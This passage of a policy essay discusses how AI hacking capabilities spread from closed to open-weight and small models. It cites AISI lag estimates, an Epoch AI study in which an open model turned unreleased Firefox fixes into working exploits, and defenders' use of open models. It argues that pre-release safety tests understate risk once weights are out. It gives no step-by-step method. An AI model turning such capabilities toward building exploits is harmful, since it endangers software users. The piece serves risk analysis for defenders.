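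The spread is easiest to measure in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the open release of highly capable hacking models a "persistent and irreversible" risk. It regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses, using the best closed models, before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI put this lag at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten.

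The abilities are already practical. In research Epoch AI published in October 2026, the open model GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

An attacker who can spend $1,000 doesn't need to wait for GLM-5.2's abilities to fit on a gaming card, because they can rent a server instead. The forecasts are therefore less useful for estimating when a capable attacker could first misuse an ability than for estimating how many people could do so later. A small model would remove most of the cost of each attempt. It would also remove the need for a server rental company, which might notice the activity or answer a request from the police.

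Which dangerous abilities spread first depends on what small models can hold. If parameters mainly store knowledge, hacking should reach small models sooner than misuse that depends on obscure technical facts. An attack on a program either works or fails, so a developer can train a model for it much as Weibo trained one for mathematics. Specialised knowledge of biology would take longer to fit into a small model, although a search tool or a collection of papers could supply some of it. If the number of parameters needed for general ability falls as fast as the densing law suggests, dangerous abilities would not spread in this order, and defenders would have to prepare for all of them at about the same time.

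Learning efficiency affects how well defenders can prepare. A model that has only practised known kinds of attack is most dangerous to people who haven't fixed known weaknesses, so ordinary maintenance helps a great deal against it. A model that can explore an unfamiliar system and work out its rules could find weaknesses that nobody has listed. Low scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games are mildly reassuring, but software has far more familiar patterns than those games.

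Defenders gain from small models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can protect against millions more. A critic quoted in the article replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The critic seems right about organisations with few technical staff, which are slow to install even the fixes they already have. The article also says that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of new models reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

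If capability belongs to the whole system, a safety test before release measures the weights only with the harness that exists on the day. After release, people will build better harnesses, train the model further and connect it to new tools, and the developer can't recall the copies. A model that narrowly fails to carry out an attack before release may succeed a year later with the same weights, so it would need to fail by a wide margin before the developer could treat the failure as evidence of safety.
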